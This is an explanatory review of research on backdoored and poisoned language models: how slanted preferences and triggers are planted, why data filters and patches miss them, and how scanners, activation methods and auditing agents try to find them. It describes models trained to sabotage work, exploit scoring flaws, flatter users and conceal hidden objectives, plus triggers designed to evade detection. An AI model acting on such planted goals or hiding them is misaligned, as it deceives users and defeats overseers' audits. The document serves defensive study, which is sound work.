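The clean model scored 0.13. Negative backdoors triggered by a word averaged between 0.17 and 0.22, depending on the method, while those triggered by the topic averaged between 0.21 and 0.48. The researchers suggest that a topic trigger changes the model more broadly than a single word does. Most of the backdoored models stayed within five points of the clean model's 46% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The most negative model, which scored 0.61, got only 21% on the exam, where guessing would give about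 25%, so the training had badly damaged it as well as biasing it.

Positive backdoors hardly changed the score. The best reached 0.10, an improvement of 0.03. The researchers agree with Yan and colleagues that a model that is already positive has little room to become more so, but they also attribute the small effect to praise being harder to learn. The clean model had a higher perplexity on the positive training answers (6.1 to 7.5, depending on the topic) than on the negative ones (5.4 to 6.0), so it had to change more to produce them.

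This second explanation is weaker than it looks, because the scale was poorly suited to measuring praise. GPT-5-nano was instructed to score an answer 0 if it had no negativity, so a neutral answer and a glowing one could both get 0. Yan and colleagues, who counted positive answers directly, found that positive poison shifted answers about abortion by 37.5 points, compared with 22 points for negative poison. When the February group used Yan and colleagues' method on a different model, the scores for positive backdoors on abortion were 0.11 or 0.12, almost the same as the clean model's. Much of the apparent difficulty probably arises because the models are already friendly and the scale can't measure extra friendliness. These results therefore don't show that praise is hard to plant, which matters because a company promoting its own product would want praise.

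### A preference that data filters miss

A slant is hard to see in a model's answers, and checking the training data can also miss it. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) showed in *Phantom Transfer* that this can happen even when the defender knows what to look for. Their fine-tuning data looked like ordinary short answers to everyday requests, but it made models favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. They measured this by asking each model, in 50 different wordings, to name its favourite in the relevant category.

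Models trained on clean data almost never named the target. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, trained on a random 90% of the poisoned data, named Reagan 80% of the time, Catholicism 64%, the United Kingdom 50% and Stalin 33%. Google's Gemma 3 had written that data, so the effect passed between unrelated models, which hidden signals of this kind had largely failed to do in earlier research. The strength of the effect was hard to predict. In further tests with smaller datasets, Qwen3 named Reagan 96% of the time and Gemma 4 named him 6% of the time.

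Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences on the data, some of which used information that no real defender would have, such as the identity of the target. Four filters, based on word counts or on a language model's judgement, flagged at most 6% of the poisoned examples. The simpler versions flagged a similar or larger share of clean data. After the language-model judge given the most information had removed every example it flagged, GPT-4.1 still named the United Kingdom 56% of the time. A classifier trained on samples of the same poison eliminated the favouritism towards Stalin but not towards the other three targets.

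Rewriting every answer with another model had more effect than the "marginal reductions" the researchers describe. It weakened the preference in several cases, but a developer couldn't rely on it. In GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller version of GPT-4.1, it cut mentions of Reagan from 78% to 24%, but mentions of the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%.

Nobody has yet identified which part of the data acts as the poison. The effect survived the removal of examples with a recognisable link to the target, and it often survived paraphrasing, so it doesn't depend entirely on those examples or on exact wording. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations between ways of writing and particular subjects, so that faint traces across thousands of answers add up. Answers to open-ended requests carried more of the effect than answers with few acceptable forms, which fits this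 idea. But another dataset they made, which praised the target openly, usually had a weaker effect, a result they call confusing.

The attack is less alarming for a developer who gets data from many contributors. Every example in the main datasets was poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, the share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. The model stayed the same in these tests, so they are better evidence than the Boeing and Airbus results that a general preference depends on the share. Someone who supplies an entire dataset is therefore a bigger threat than someone who contributes a few examples.

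Second, the preference is easy to notice when a model names Reagan as its favourite four times out of five. When the researchers questioned poisoned models directly, a judge found something odd in 100% of the evaluations, compared with 30% for a clean model. Direct questions worked much less well on a version whose favouritism depended on a trigger.

### How many answers it takes to see a slant

When the data looks clean, a tester can still count answers. Suppose the retailer's assistant and a clean model each answer the same 400 router questions. The assistant names Brand A in 31% of its answers and the clean model in 22%. The standard test divides the difference by the amount of random variation to expect if the two models were really the same:

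z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p̄(1 − p̄) × 2/n)

= 0.09 / √(0.265 × 0.735 × 2/400) ≈ 2.9

Here p̄ is the average of the two rates and n is the number of answers from each model. Chance alone would produce a difference this large, in either direction, about four times in a thousand. The true difference is probably between 3 and 15 percentage points.

That calculation assumes the tester suspected Brand A from the start. A tester who checked 1,000 brands would expect about four to have a z of 2.9 or more by chance. A suitable threshold for that many comparisons is about 4.1, which the same difference would reach with 800 answers from each model.

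A trigger makes the slant much harder to find. Suppose the assistant names Brand A 90% of the time on the affected questions and 22% of the time otherwise, and that only 1 question in 100 is affected. Its overall rate is then 0.99 × 22% + 0.01 × 90% = 22.68%, a rise of 0.68 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

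answers from each model, or about 59,000. The number grows roughly with the square of the trigger's rarity:

| Questions affected | Overall rate for Brand A | Rise | Answers needed from each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 68 points | About 10 |
| 1 in 10 | 28.8% | 6.8 points | About 640 |
| 1 in 100 | 22.68% | 0.68 points | About 59,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22.07% | 0.07 points | About 5.8 million |

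A tester who already knew the trigger could ask only the affected questions, and would need about 10 answers instead of 59,000. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's detection method uses this by checking whether the model treats any trigger on a list of candidates differently. It can't find a name that isn't on the list, and the same problem arises with the models in *ToxScreen* that were steered towards particular entities.

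Generating 59,000 answers isn't especially expensive. It's harder to write test questions that mention the trigger as often as real customers do. If the trigger is a home office and no test question mentions one, generating more answers won't help.

All these figures are also valid only if there is a clean model to compare with. A company that fine-tuned an open-weight model can use the original if it trusts that model. If the poison was in the pretraining data, there may be no clean version, and an older or rival model could favour different brands for legitimate reasons, such as newer reviews. The tester should also switch off web search, because manipulated search results can bias an assistant's answers even when its weights have not been poisoned.

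### Taking the slant out

The February 2026 group also tested whether two existing methods could remove its backdoors. CROW is a short extra training run that makes the model's internal processing more consistent. CleanGen doesn't change the weights. It runs a clean model alongside the suspect one, compares the two, and replaces any tokens that look suspicious.

CROW reduced the average negativity of backdoors triggered by a word to between 0.14 and 0.19, close to the clean model's 0.13. But it had little effect on backdoors made with Yan and colleagues' method, where the average went from 0.37 to 0.39 with one form of training data and from 0.48 to 0.44 with the other. In one case the score rose from 0.45 to 0.67. CROW also damaged the models, cutting average MMLU scores for the negative backdoors from about 36–46% to 29–40%. Some models trained to be positive became more negative than the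 clean model, and one reached 0.36.

CleanGen brought average negativity down to 0.13 or 0.14 for every type of negative backdoor, while MMLU scores stayed within two points of the clean model's. But it needs a helper model in memory alongside the poisoned one, which doubles the computation. The test also favoured CleanGen, because the helper was the original model from before the backdoor training. A company that still had that model could use it instead, unless the later training had added something worth keeping. Because CleanGen doesn't change the weights, the slant returns as soon as someone runs the poisoned model on its own.

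## Why is a behaviour in the weights harder to remove than one in a prompt?

An operator can read a system prompt, find the bad line and delete it. A behaviour planted in the weights is harder to remove because it is spread over many of them, with no single line to delete. CleanGen and the repairs that companies often try first leave the poisoned weights unchanged. If the behaviour is a backdoor, the developer may not know which inputs to test after a repair.

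### Repairing a prompt, a memory or a setting

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up unsupported claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt at about 3:15 that morning. The change bypassed the company's review process and told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The problem was over within a few hours, according to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

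If xAI's account is right, the repair was easy because the weights had not changed. The company could compare the prompt with the last approved version, restore the old text to bring back Grok's earlier behaviour, and check the result by asking the same questions again. xAI also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, which records every change to a file. When xAI adjusted the prompt in July because Grok 4 had been searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own, the blogger Simon Willison could link to the exact line the company had added.

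Outsiders can't always audit a prompt this easily. The same month, xAI blamed a series of antisemitic answers on a system prompt and quoted some of its text. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that this text was missing from the prompt history xAI had published, so nobody relying on that history could have found it. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, before the one in May, according to The Decoder (2025). But these were failures of review and record-keeping, and xAI could still read the prompt it was running.

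A note in an assistant's memory is as readable as a prompt. Microsoft (2026) found its examples of recommendation poisoning by reviewing 60 days of links in email traffic. These were attempts, and their success varied between assistants. When an attempt succeeds, the planted note is simple to remove. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, lists its saved memories and lets the user delete one or turn the feature off. However, Microsoft warns that users may not realise anything is wrong or know how to check. Each affected user has to find and delete their own planted note, whereas an operator can correct a system prompt once for everybody.

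Settings are also easy to change, but changing one may not remove the cause of a behaviour. OpenAI retired ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. GPT-5.5 never offered that personality, yet OpenAI found that it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had. Retiring the personality had removed the strongest trigger, but the habit was also in the training data and the weights.

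| Step | System prompt | Stored memory | Setting | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | Read the text | Read the saved notes | Compare answers with it on and off | Infer it from the model's behaviour or activations |
| Compare with an earlier version | Look for changed lines | Look for notes the user did not create | Check what changed and when | Training may have changed almost every weight, and the numbers do not show what each change does |
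| Remove it | Delete the line | Delete the note | Switch it off | Change weights that also serve other purposes |
| Check the repair | Confirm that the line is gone and repeat the questions | Confirm that the note is gone and start a new conversation | Repeat the questions | Test the model, possibly without knowing the trigger |

### Repairing a fault from training

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update's training had made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the problem was clear by Sunday, and that late that night staff changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

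OpenAI had no single mistake to remove, because the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the reward that kept flattery in check. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Restoring the old version removed the fault without anyone having to locate it in the weights, but also undid whatever the update had improved.

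OpenAI could not have confirmed a more selective repair with its usual checks, because they had failed to detect the fault. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI did not test specifically for sycophancy before release.

Fortune (2025) reported experts' view that targeted fixes might reduce sycophancy slightly, but that fully addressing it would require larger changes to how developers build and train models. Backdoors may be easier to fix than this suggests, because a backdoor can be one narrow response to one phrase, whereas sycophancy is a broad tendency found across the industry.

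A developer can't write an instruction against a planted behaviour it doesn't know about. The goblin habit was narrower, but OpenAI still had to know what it was before it could suppress it. The Decoder quotes the Codex instruction, in which OpenAI told GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other creature unless it was clearly relevant. OpenAI had identified several of these words while investigating the model's fine-tuning data.

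### Where backdoors sit inside a model

If a backdoor had its own small set of weights, a developer who found them could remove them and leave the rest alone. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested whether backdoors are separate in this way in Gaperon, a family of French and English models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. Gaperon's developers had planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining. One three-word trigger makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

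Each layer of these models contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block called an MLP, which processes the information at each token. To find the heads involved in the backdoor, the researchers used a technique called activation patching. They ran the model on passages with the real trigger and recorded each head's average output. Then they ran it with a fake trigger of the same length, replaced one head's output with the recorded one, and measured how far this raised the probability of *y*, the first token of the French or German continuation:

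Δ = log p(*y* | fake trigger, one head replaced) − log p(*y* | fake trigger)

A large Δ means that the head carries information about the trigger. The researchers ranked the heads by Δ, then made a second ranking of the heads that carry information about ordinary French or German text. They compared the top ten heads in each ranking using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared between three and six heads. Two random lists would be expected to score below 0.01.

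Switching off the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German, both after the trigger and in ordinary German passages. A developer who removed the backdoor this way would also damage the model's German. The French results were less clear. The two larger models showed no significant effect, which Lasnier and colleagues attribute to the large amount of French in those models' training data.

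Some overlap is expected with this behaviour, because a backdoor that produces German has to use whatever the model uses to produce German. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing parts of a model in the same way.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-weight model. In the early layers, many attention heads combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the last token. No single head contributed more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together contributed 20 to 25%. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that is hard to recognise as French. Simple classifiers trained to tell French from English by the model's activations labelled the triggered text as English through most of the middle and later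 layers. In the last layer, the MLP turns the signal into French words, and it accounted for about 62% of the effect.

This backdoor's whole signal passes through a single position in the text, the last token of the trigger, and corrupting the activations there at any layer removed almost all of the preference for French. But a defender could do this only if they knew where the trigger ended, and the corruption sometimes made the model write nonsense. Kulumba and colleagues did not measure how much it harmed the model's ordinary French. They also studied only one trigger in one model, because the German backdoor gave results too noisy to interpret.

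Recognising a backdoor inside a model is also easier than controlling it. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, examined the two smaller Gaperon models with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites an activation *x* as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *h*ⱼ*d*ⱼ

Here *b* is a constant, *d*ⱼ is the direction of feature *j* and *h*ⱼ is its strength, which is zero for most features at any one time. To test whether a feature matters, the researchers set its *h*ⱼ to zero and checked whether the trigger still worked.

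Features that recognise a backdoor's trigger almost perfectly can be of little use for removing the backdoor. Many features in the attention and MLP parts of the model identified triggered prompts this well, but switching them off rarely stopped the model from changing to French. Features in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, gave more control. In the best case, switching off a set of them cut the share of French answers by 79 percentage points. A second type of sparse autoencoder found residual-stream features that recognised the trigger just as well, but switching those off cut the share by at most 6 points.

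### Some backdoors are concentrated enough to target

Other researchers have found backdoors that depend on a very small part of the model. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. They then attached an on-off switch to every neuron (one output of a layer's arithmetic). They trained the switches to turn off as few neurons as possible while making the model answer triggered prompts normally and keeping its other answers the same.

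One backdoor made Llama refuse every request that contained the trigger. Switching off 0.42% of the neurons cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to zero on prompts like those used to plant it, and to 0.4% on a different set. The model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 72.5% to 72.0%, and its MMLU score fell from 68.8% to 67.2%. The repair worked less well on a backdoor that made Llama misclassify news articles written in a certain style. That backdoor still worked on 15% of articles like those in the training set and 30% of articles from another source.

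These are strong results, but training the switches requires triggered examples, so the method can't be used against a trigger nobody has found. In a model of this size, 0.42% of the neurons also still involves tens of millions of weights.

Yu and colleagues also conclude that the backdoor is separate from the model's general abilities, but their own figures make this doubtful. In a second search, they found a set of about 1.7% of Llama's neurons that could produce the refusals without the rest of the network. Judging by the overlap they report, nearly all of those neurons were still active in the repaired model. The repair seems to have disabled something the backdoor needed while leaving most of the neurons it used in place.

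Removing even a few neurons can also badly damage a model. When the researchers left out one step in training the switches, the method removed only 0.10% of the neurons, but the model stopped working, and both the attack success rate and the GSM8K score fell to zero.

Studies of other models disagree about where backdoors are. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) identified MLPs as the most important part. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), disabling single attention heads in certain layers cut attack success by 38 to 60%, far more than any one head contributed in Gaperon. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) cites one earlier study that suppressed a backdoor by disabling about 3% of a model's heads, and another that found signs of backdoors mostly in the deeper layers. Backdoors can be concentrated in large models too. On a Llama 2 model with 70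 billion weights, the method in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) cut the average success rate of four attacks from 56.5% to 7.3%.

The type of poison may explain some of the disagreement. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) found that models encoded backdoors differently depending on whether the poisoned examples had wrong or correct labels, although it tested mainly classification tasks. The stage of training could also matter. Gaperon learned its backdoors during pretraining, whereas the models in *SafeSeek* learned theirs in a short fine-tuning run, which may have left a more compact change. The two sets of experiments also used different behaviours and search methods, so the role of training stage is only a guess.

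### What a patch leaves in place

If a developer can't find the right weights to change, adding an instruction to the system prompt is not a reliable substitute. The instruction is just more input to the same weights, and a strong trigger can outweigh it.

Suppose that the shopping assistant names Brand A in 22% of its answers to ordinary router questions and in 90% when the trigger is present. In log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), these are −1.27 and 2.20, so the trigger adds about 3.5. The retailer then adds an instruction not to favour any brand, which lowers the log-odds by 2 on every question:

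| Question | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22% | 4% |
| Triggered | 90% | 55% |

A tester who tried only ordinary questions would see Brand A almost disappear and might think the problem was solved. Real instructions have less uniform effects, and some have hardly any. The instruction that Yan and colleagues tried on their poisoned Alpaca model barely changed the model's slant.

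A filter on the answers has a different weakness, because it has to detect bad answers, which is possible with gibberish but much harder with a plausible recommendation. A filter that deleted every mention of Brand A would also delete the recommendations a clean model would have made, and one that checked each answer separately could not tell these from biased recommendations.

Blocking the trigger before it reaches the model works only if the operator knows the trigger, and a filter that looks only for the exact wording may miss variants that also work. When Kulumba and colleagues rearranged the three words of the French trigger, four of the five new orders still worked at least 96% of the time. In its research on backdoor detection, Microsoft also found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often activate the backdoor.

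These patches can still help. OpenAI's system prompt change limited the harm from GPT-4o while the company prepared the rollback, and a company that runs its own model can filter every conversation at once. But the protection lasts only as long as the patch is in place. OpenAI published a command for removing the goblin instruction, and that command would have no purpose if GPT-5.5 had lost the habit.

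The limits of a patch matter most for openly released models, because anyone who downloads the weights supplies their own system prompt and filters, or uses none. The developer can recommend a prompt but can't make people use it, and anyone who fine-tunes the model starts from weights that still contain the planted behaviour. If the developer later manages to repair the weights, it can publish a corrected version but can't recall or update copies people have already downloaded.

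## Can a hidden behaviour be found when its trigger is unknown?

The most precise ways of removing a backdoor, such as those of Kim and colleagues and *SafeSeek*, start from prompts that set it off. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't use these methods or check whether a repair has worked.

How much a defender needs to find depends on their goal. Someone choosing which model to download only needs to know that a model is poisoned, because they can pick another. To repair the model, a defender needs at least some inputs that set off the behaviour. To block every trigger, they need the rule that determines which inputs set it off, because a trigger can be a topic or writing style that covers an endless number of prompts.

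### What a defender has to work with

| Resource | What it allows | When a defender lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Reading activations and running any number of test prompts | The model is available only as an online service |
| The training data | Searching for the poison directly | Someone else trained the model, or the attacker deleted the poisoned examples |
| A clean reference model | Telling a planted behaviour from a normal one | The poison was in the pretraining data, or nobody released the original |
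| Knowledge of the feared behaviour | Scoring each answer automatically | The defender is looking for anything unusual |

Some methods also need a supply of triggered prompts. In 2024 Anthropic researchers used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to study "sleeper agents", models they had backdoored on purpose. The probes accurately distinguished planted behaviour from normal behaviour, and Haselhorst, Flek and Mai note in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) that they were built from generic pairs of contrasting prompts. But Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues object in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that such methods only help if the defender has prompts that activate the backdoor. A probe can detect the planted behaviour only when a triggered prompt arrives.

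### Getting a model to repeat its poison

*The Trigger in the Haystack* describes a Microsoft scanner that needs only the model's weights. It gets candidate triggers from training data the model has memorised, rather than guessing them.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. Models often reproduce text from their fine-tuning data in response, and the backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean examples. On average, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the task.

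The second step uses a technique from biology for finding recurring patterns in DNA. The scanner groups outputs that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. The strings from the largest group become the candidates.

In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each sequence *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts, and computes a score:

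score(*x*) = average over prompts of (γ*A* + δ*H* − ζ*D*)

*A* is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. It tends to be low for a real trigger, because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. *H* is the entropy of the output, which measures how widely probability is spread across the possible next tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability and about 6.9 when 1,000 tokens are equally likely. A trigger that forces a fixed answer brings it close to zero. *D* measures how improbable the model's usual answer has become, so it is high for a trigger. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each part, and small penalties rule out candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

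Finally, it checks whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. For backdoors with a fixed output, it asks 24 simple questions and measures how much more alike the answers become. For backdoors that insert security flaws into code, it uses a program to look for known flaws and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles their frequency.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It caught 36 of the 41 that repeated a fixed hostile sentence and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one was nearly flagged when an ordinary phrase about becoming a doctor made its answers unusually similar.

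Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. Zero false alarms in 13 models is compatible with a true rate of up to about 25% at 95% confidence. The reported results for clean models also cover only the test for fixed outputs. Suppose someone scans a public collection of 10,000 models, 10 of which have a backdoor, and the scanner catches nine of them. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it would also flag about 100 clean models, so only about one in 12 flagged models would have a backdoor.

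The scanner does not need to recover the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to parts of it. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was more selective. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* also reports that alternative trigger words worked, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a working trigger that looked nothing like the planted one.

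Three of the five misses among the fixed-output models happened because the scoring step scored pieces of the hostile sentence higher than the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was never on the list of candidates.

The scanner was also tested under favourable conditions. Half of the fine-tuning examples in the fixed-output models were poisoned, and all of these contained the same trigger and response, which made them easy to memorise. There is little reason to expect as much memorisation from 250 documents scattered through a pretraining corpus. Haselhorst and colleagues tried the approach on a backdoor triggered by a topic and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

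The scanner's tests relied on some knowledge of the planted behaviour, although its developers say it assumes none. The tests used different values of γ and δ, and a different final check, for each of the two kinds of backdoor. A user who didn't know what to look for would have to run both versions, and neither would detect a model that favoured Brand A. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed outputs and recommends using it alongside other defences.

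### Trying candidates one by one

A defender who knows which behaviour to look for can test candidate triggers directly. *ToxScreen*, released in July 2026, provides about 800 backdoored models for testing this approach, each with 1 to 70 billion weights. Each backdoor is designed to make the model do one of four things: answer harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, write in a very negative tone, or be negative about one named person. The defender has the weights and a way to measure the behaviour, but no training data or clean reference model.

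One way to search for an unknown trigger is to start with a short string, use the model to compute which token swaps would most increase the probability of the feared behaviour, make a promising swap and repeat. Three versions of this search never found a planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something it should refuse, even if the model has no backdoor. This is unsurprising because the search stops at any string that produces the behaviour, and there are many more jailbreaks than triggers.

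A simpler token look-up did better. The researchers collected about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each one into about 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and ranked in the top three in 17.

However, the researchers had added the planted trigger to the list themselves, and they inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. The experiment therefore shows that a defender can often recognise a trigger that is already on the list, which is easier than finding one. This may not matter much for a single-token trigger, since a defender could test the whole vocabulary. The look-up took about 3.6 million prompts per model, but testing every pair of those 24,000 tokens would take about 86 billion.

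The look-up was also unreliable when a model misbehaved easily, because the trigger got lost among other candidates. This contradicts the abstract's claim that the look-up works "wherever the backdoor is effective". Llama 3.1 8B with the refusal backdoor answered 53% of harmful requests when given the median random token. In Qwen3 4B, a refusal trigger ranked 345th. A trigger that made the same model label harmful requests as safe ranked first, but this meant little because 97% of random tokens also had that effect.

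To separate triggers from jailbreaks, *ToxScreen* uses a second measurement. Let *B* be a number, read from the activations, that says how strongly the model is inclined to refuse. The method computes how much a small change to the input alters the effect of the weights on *B*:

**M** = ∂²*B* / ∂θ∂*x*

Here θ is the weights and *x* is the input. The largest singular value of **M**, σ₁, is the strongest such effect over all directions of change. A trigger tends to bypass the refusal mechanism, which lowers σ₁, so the method divides σ₁ with the candidate trigger present by σ₁ without it.

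Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. This is promising, but the threshold is 0.70 in the paper's description of the method and 0.80 in its results. Someone should test a fixed threshold on models that weren't used to choose it.

Some triggers are concepts rather than specific tokens. One set of models learned a backdoor from various phrases for Joe Biden, and in Llama 3.1 8B, phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered it, on up to 97% of prompts. A defender could find the general category this way, but not the particular person. When the trigger is the subject of the conversation, the defender has to compare large numbers of answers, as with the slanted router recommendations.

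*ToxScreen* also suggests a warning sign that doesn't involve the trigger. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, shifted by up to 10% in models with steering backdoors. But the researchers measured this shift against matching clean models, which the defender in the paper's scenario doesn't have.

### Looking for prompts on which two models differ

With a trusted clean model, a defender can search without knowing either the trigger or the behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues take a clean model and fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The defender then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and looks for the largest differences:

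*s*(*x*) = Σ (1 − cos(*h*ₗ, *h*′ₗ))

Here *h*ₗ and *h*′ₗ are the two models' activations at layer *l*, cos measures how closely they point in the same direction, and the sum runs over the layers. The score is zero if the activations point in the same direction at every layer.

Prompts that resemble the trigger also get high scores, so the defender doesn't have to guess it exactly. One test model had a backdoor that was triggered when users expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of prompts on many subjects. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and obsessive messages about other fictional series scored 2.7. An auditor who saw both near the top of the list would have good reason to try obsessive messages about Harry Potter next. When the researchers trained the backdoor to evade the method, its success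 rate fell from 100% to 48% or less, though they tried this with only one backdoor.

The method is less useful when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related subjects. The signal was also weak for political censorship in two Chinese models. Another model wrote the 518 groups without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers had asked for a few groups that were close to known triggers, which made the test easier.

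The comparison can also fail if the trigger is too common. If home offices come up in the 10,000 ordinary prompts, the clean copy may learn the bias towards Brand A too, and the difference between the two models would disappear.

Qin, Hua and colleagues instead assume that the defender knows the behaviour and wants to find its trigger. They look for a steering vector, a set of numbers that produces the behaviour when added to the model's activations, and compare it with features from a sparse autoencoder to help interpret it. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Looking for such a vector is reasonable, since Antoun and colleagues found some features in the Gaperon models that could cause the switch of language without the trigger, but a vector can produce a behaviour without revealing what normally causes it. *From Poisoned to Aware* takes a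 third approach, using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

### Auditing a model for anything suspicious

An auditor often has no candidate triggers and no particular behaviour in mind. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether people could still find a hidden objective. It trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score models' answers and to conceal this, then asked four teams to investigate. They could use methods such as searching the training data, examining the model with sparse autoencoders and testing its behaviour. Three of the four teams found the objective.

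That investigation covered one model, and a team can't repeat it once it knows the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human investigators with an AI agent and tested it on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted the behaviours using either example conversations or documents that described the behaviours, and trained every model not to admit to its own.

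The agent, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text. Tools that read or changed activations helped less.

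Behaviours that appear only in certain contexts could be almost undetectable in ordinary chat. One group of models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, but it identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the model, when it used a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation. The tool helped because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. Microsoft's scanner also gets a model to reproduce the kind of prompt on which it was trained to misbehave.

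The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest models had learned the behaviour from example conversations, as most models with fine-tuning backdoors do, and had gone through the stronger training against confession. On these models, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 extra tools than with chat alone.

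The agent often found it easier to uncover evidence than to use it. In one case, the activations pointed to competitive programming problems, which were directly related to the hidden behaviour, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of tools that provide such evidence. They also warn that behaviours planted by a narrow fine-tuning run may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually.

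People can make up for some of these failures. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's audit on five models. Three of them sabotaged work for the company but mostly behaved normally elsewhere. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per model. A researcher who reviewed the results correctly classified all five models within two hours, whereas the agent's reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur.

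The agent had found the evidence against the other two, but averaging obscured it, just as a rare trigger barely changes the overall share of answers that recommend Brand A. The researcher found that evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores. The case was easy in one respect, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

### Could an attacker make a trigger impossible to learn?

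All these searches could fail if an attacker managed to plant a trigger rule that works like a digital signature. The owner of a secret key can easily produce valid signatures, but nobody else can work out how to do so from examples. The attacker could likewise produce a new trigger each time a defender blocked an old one.

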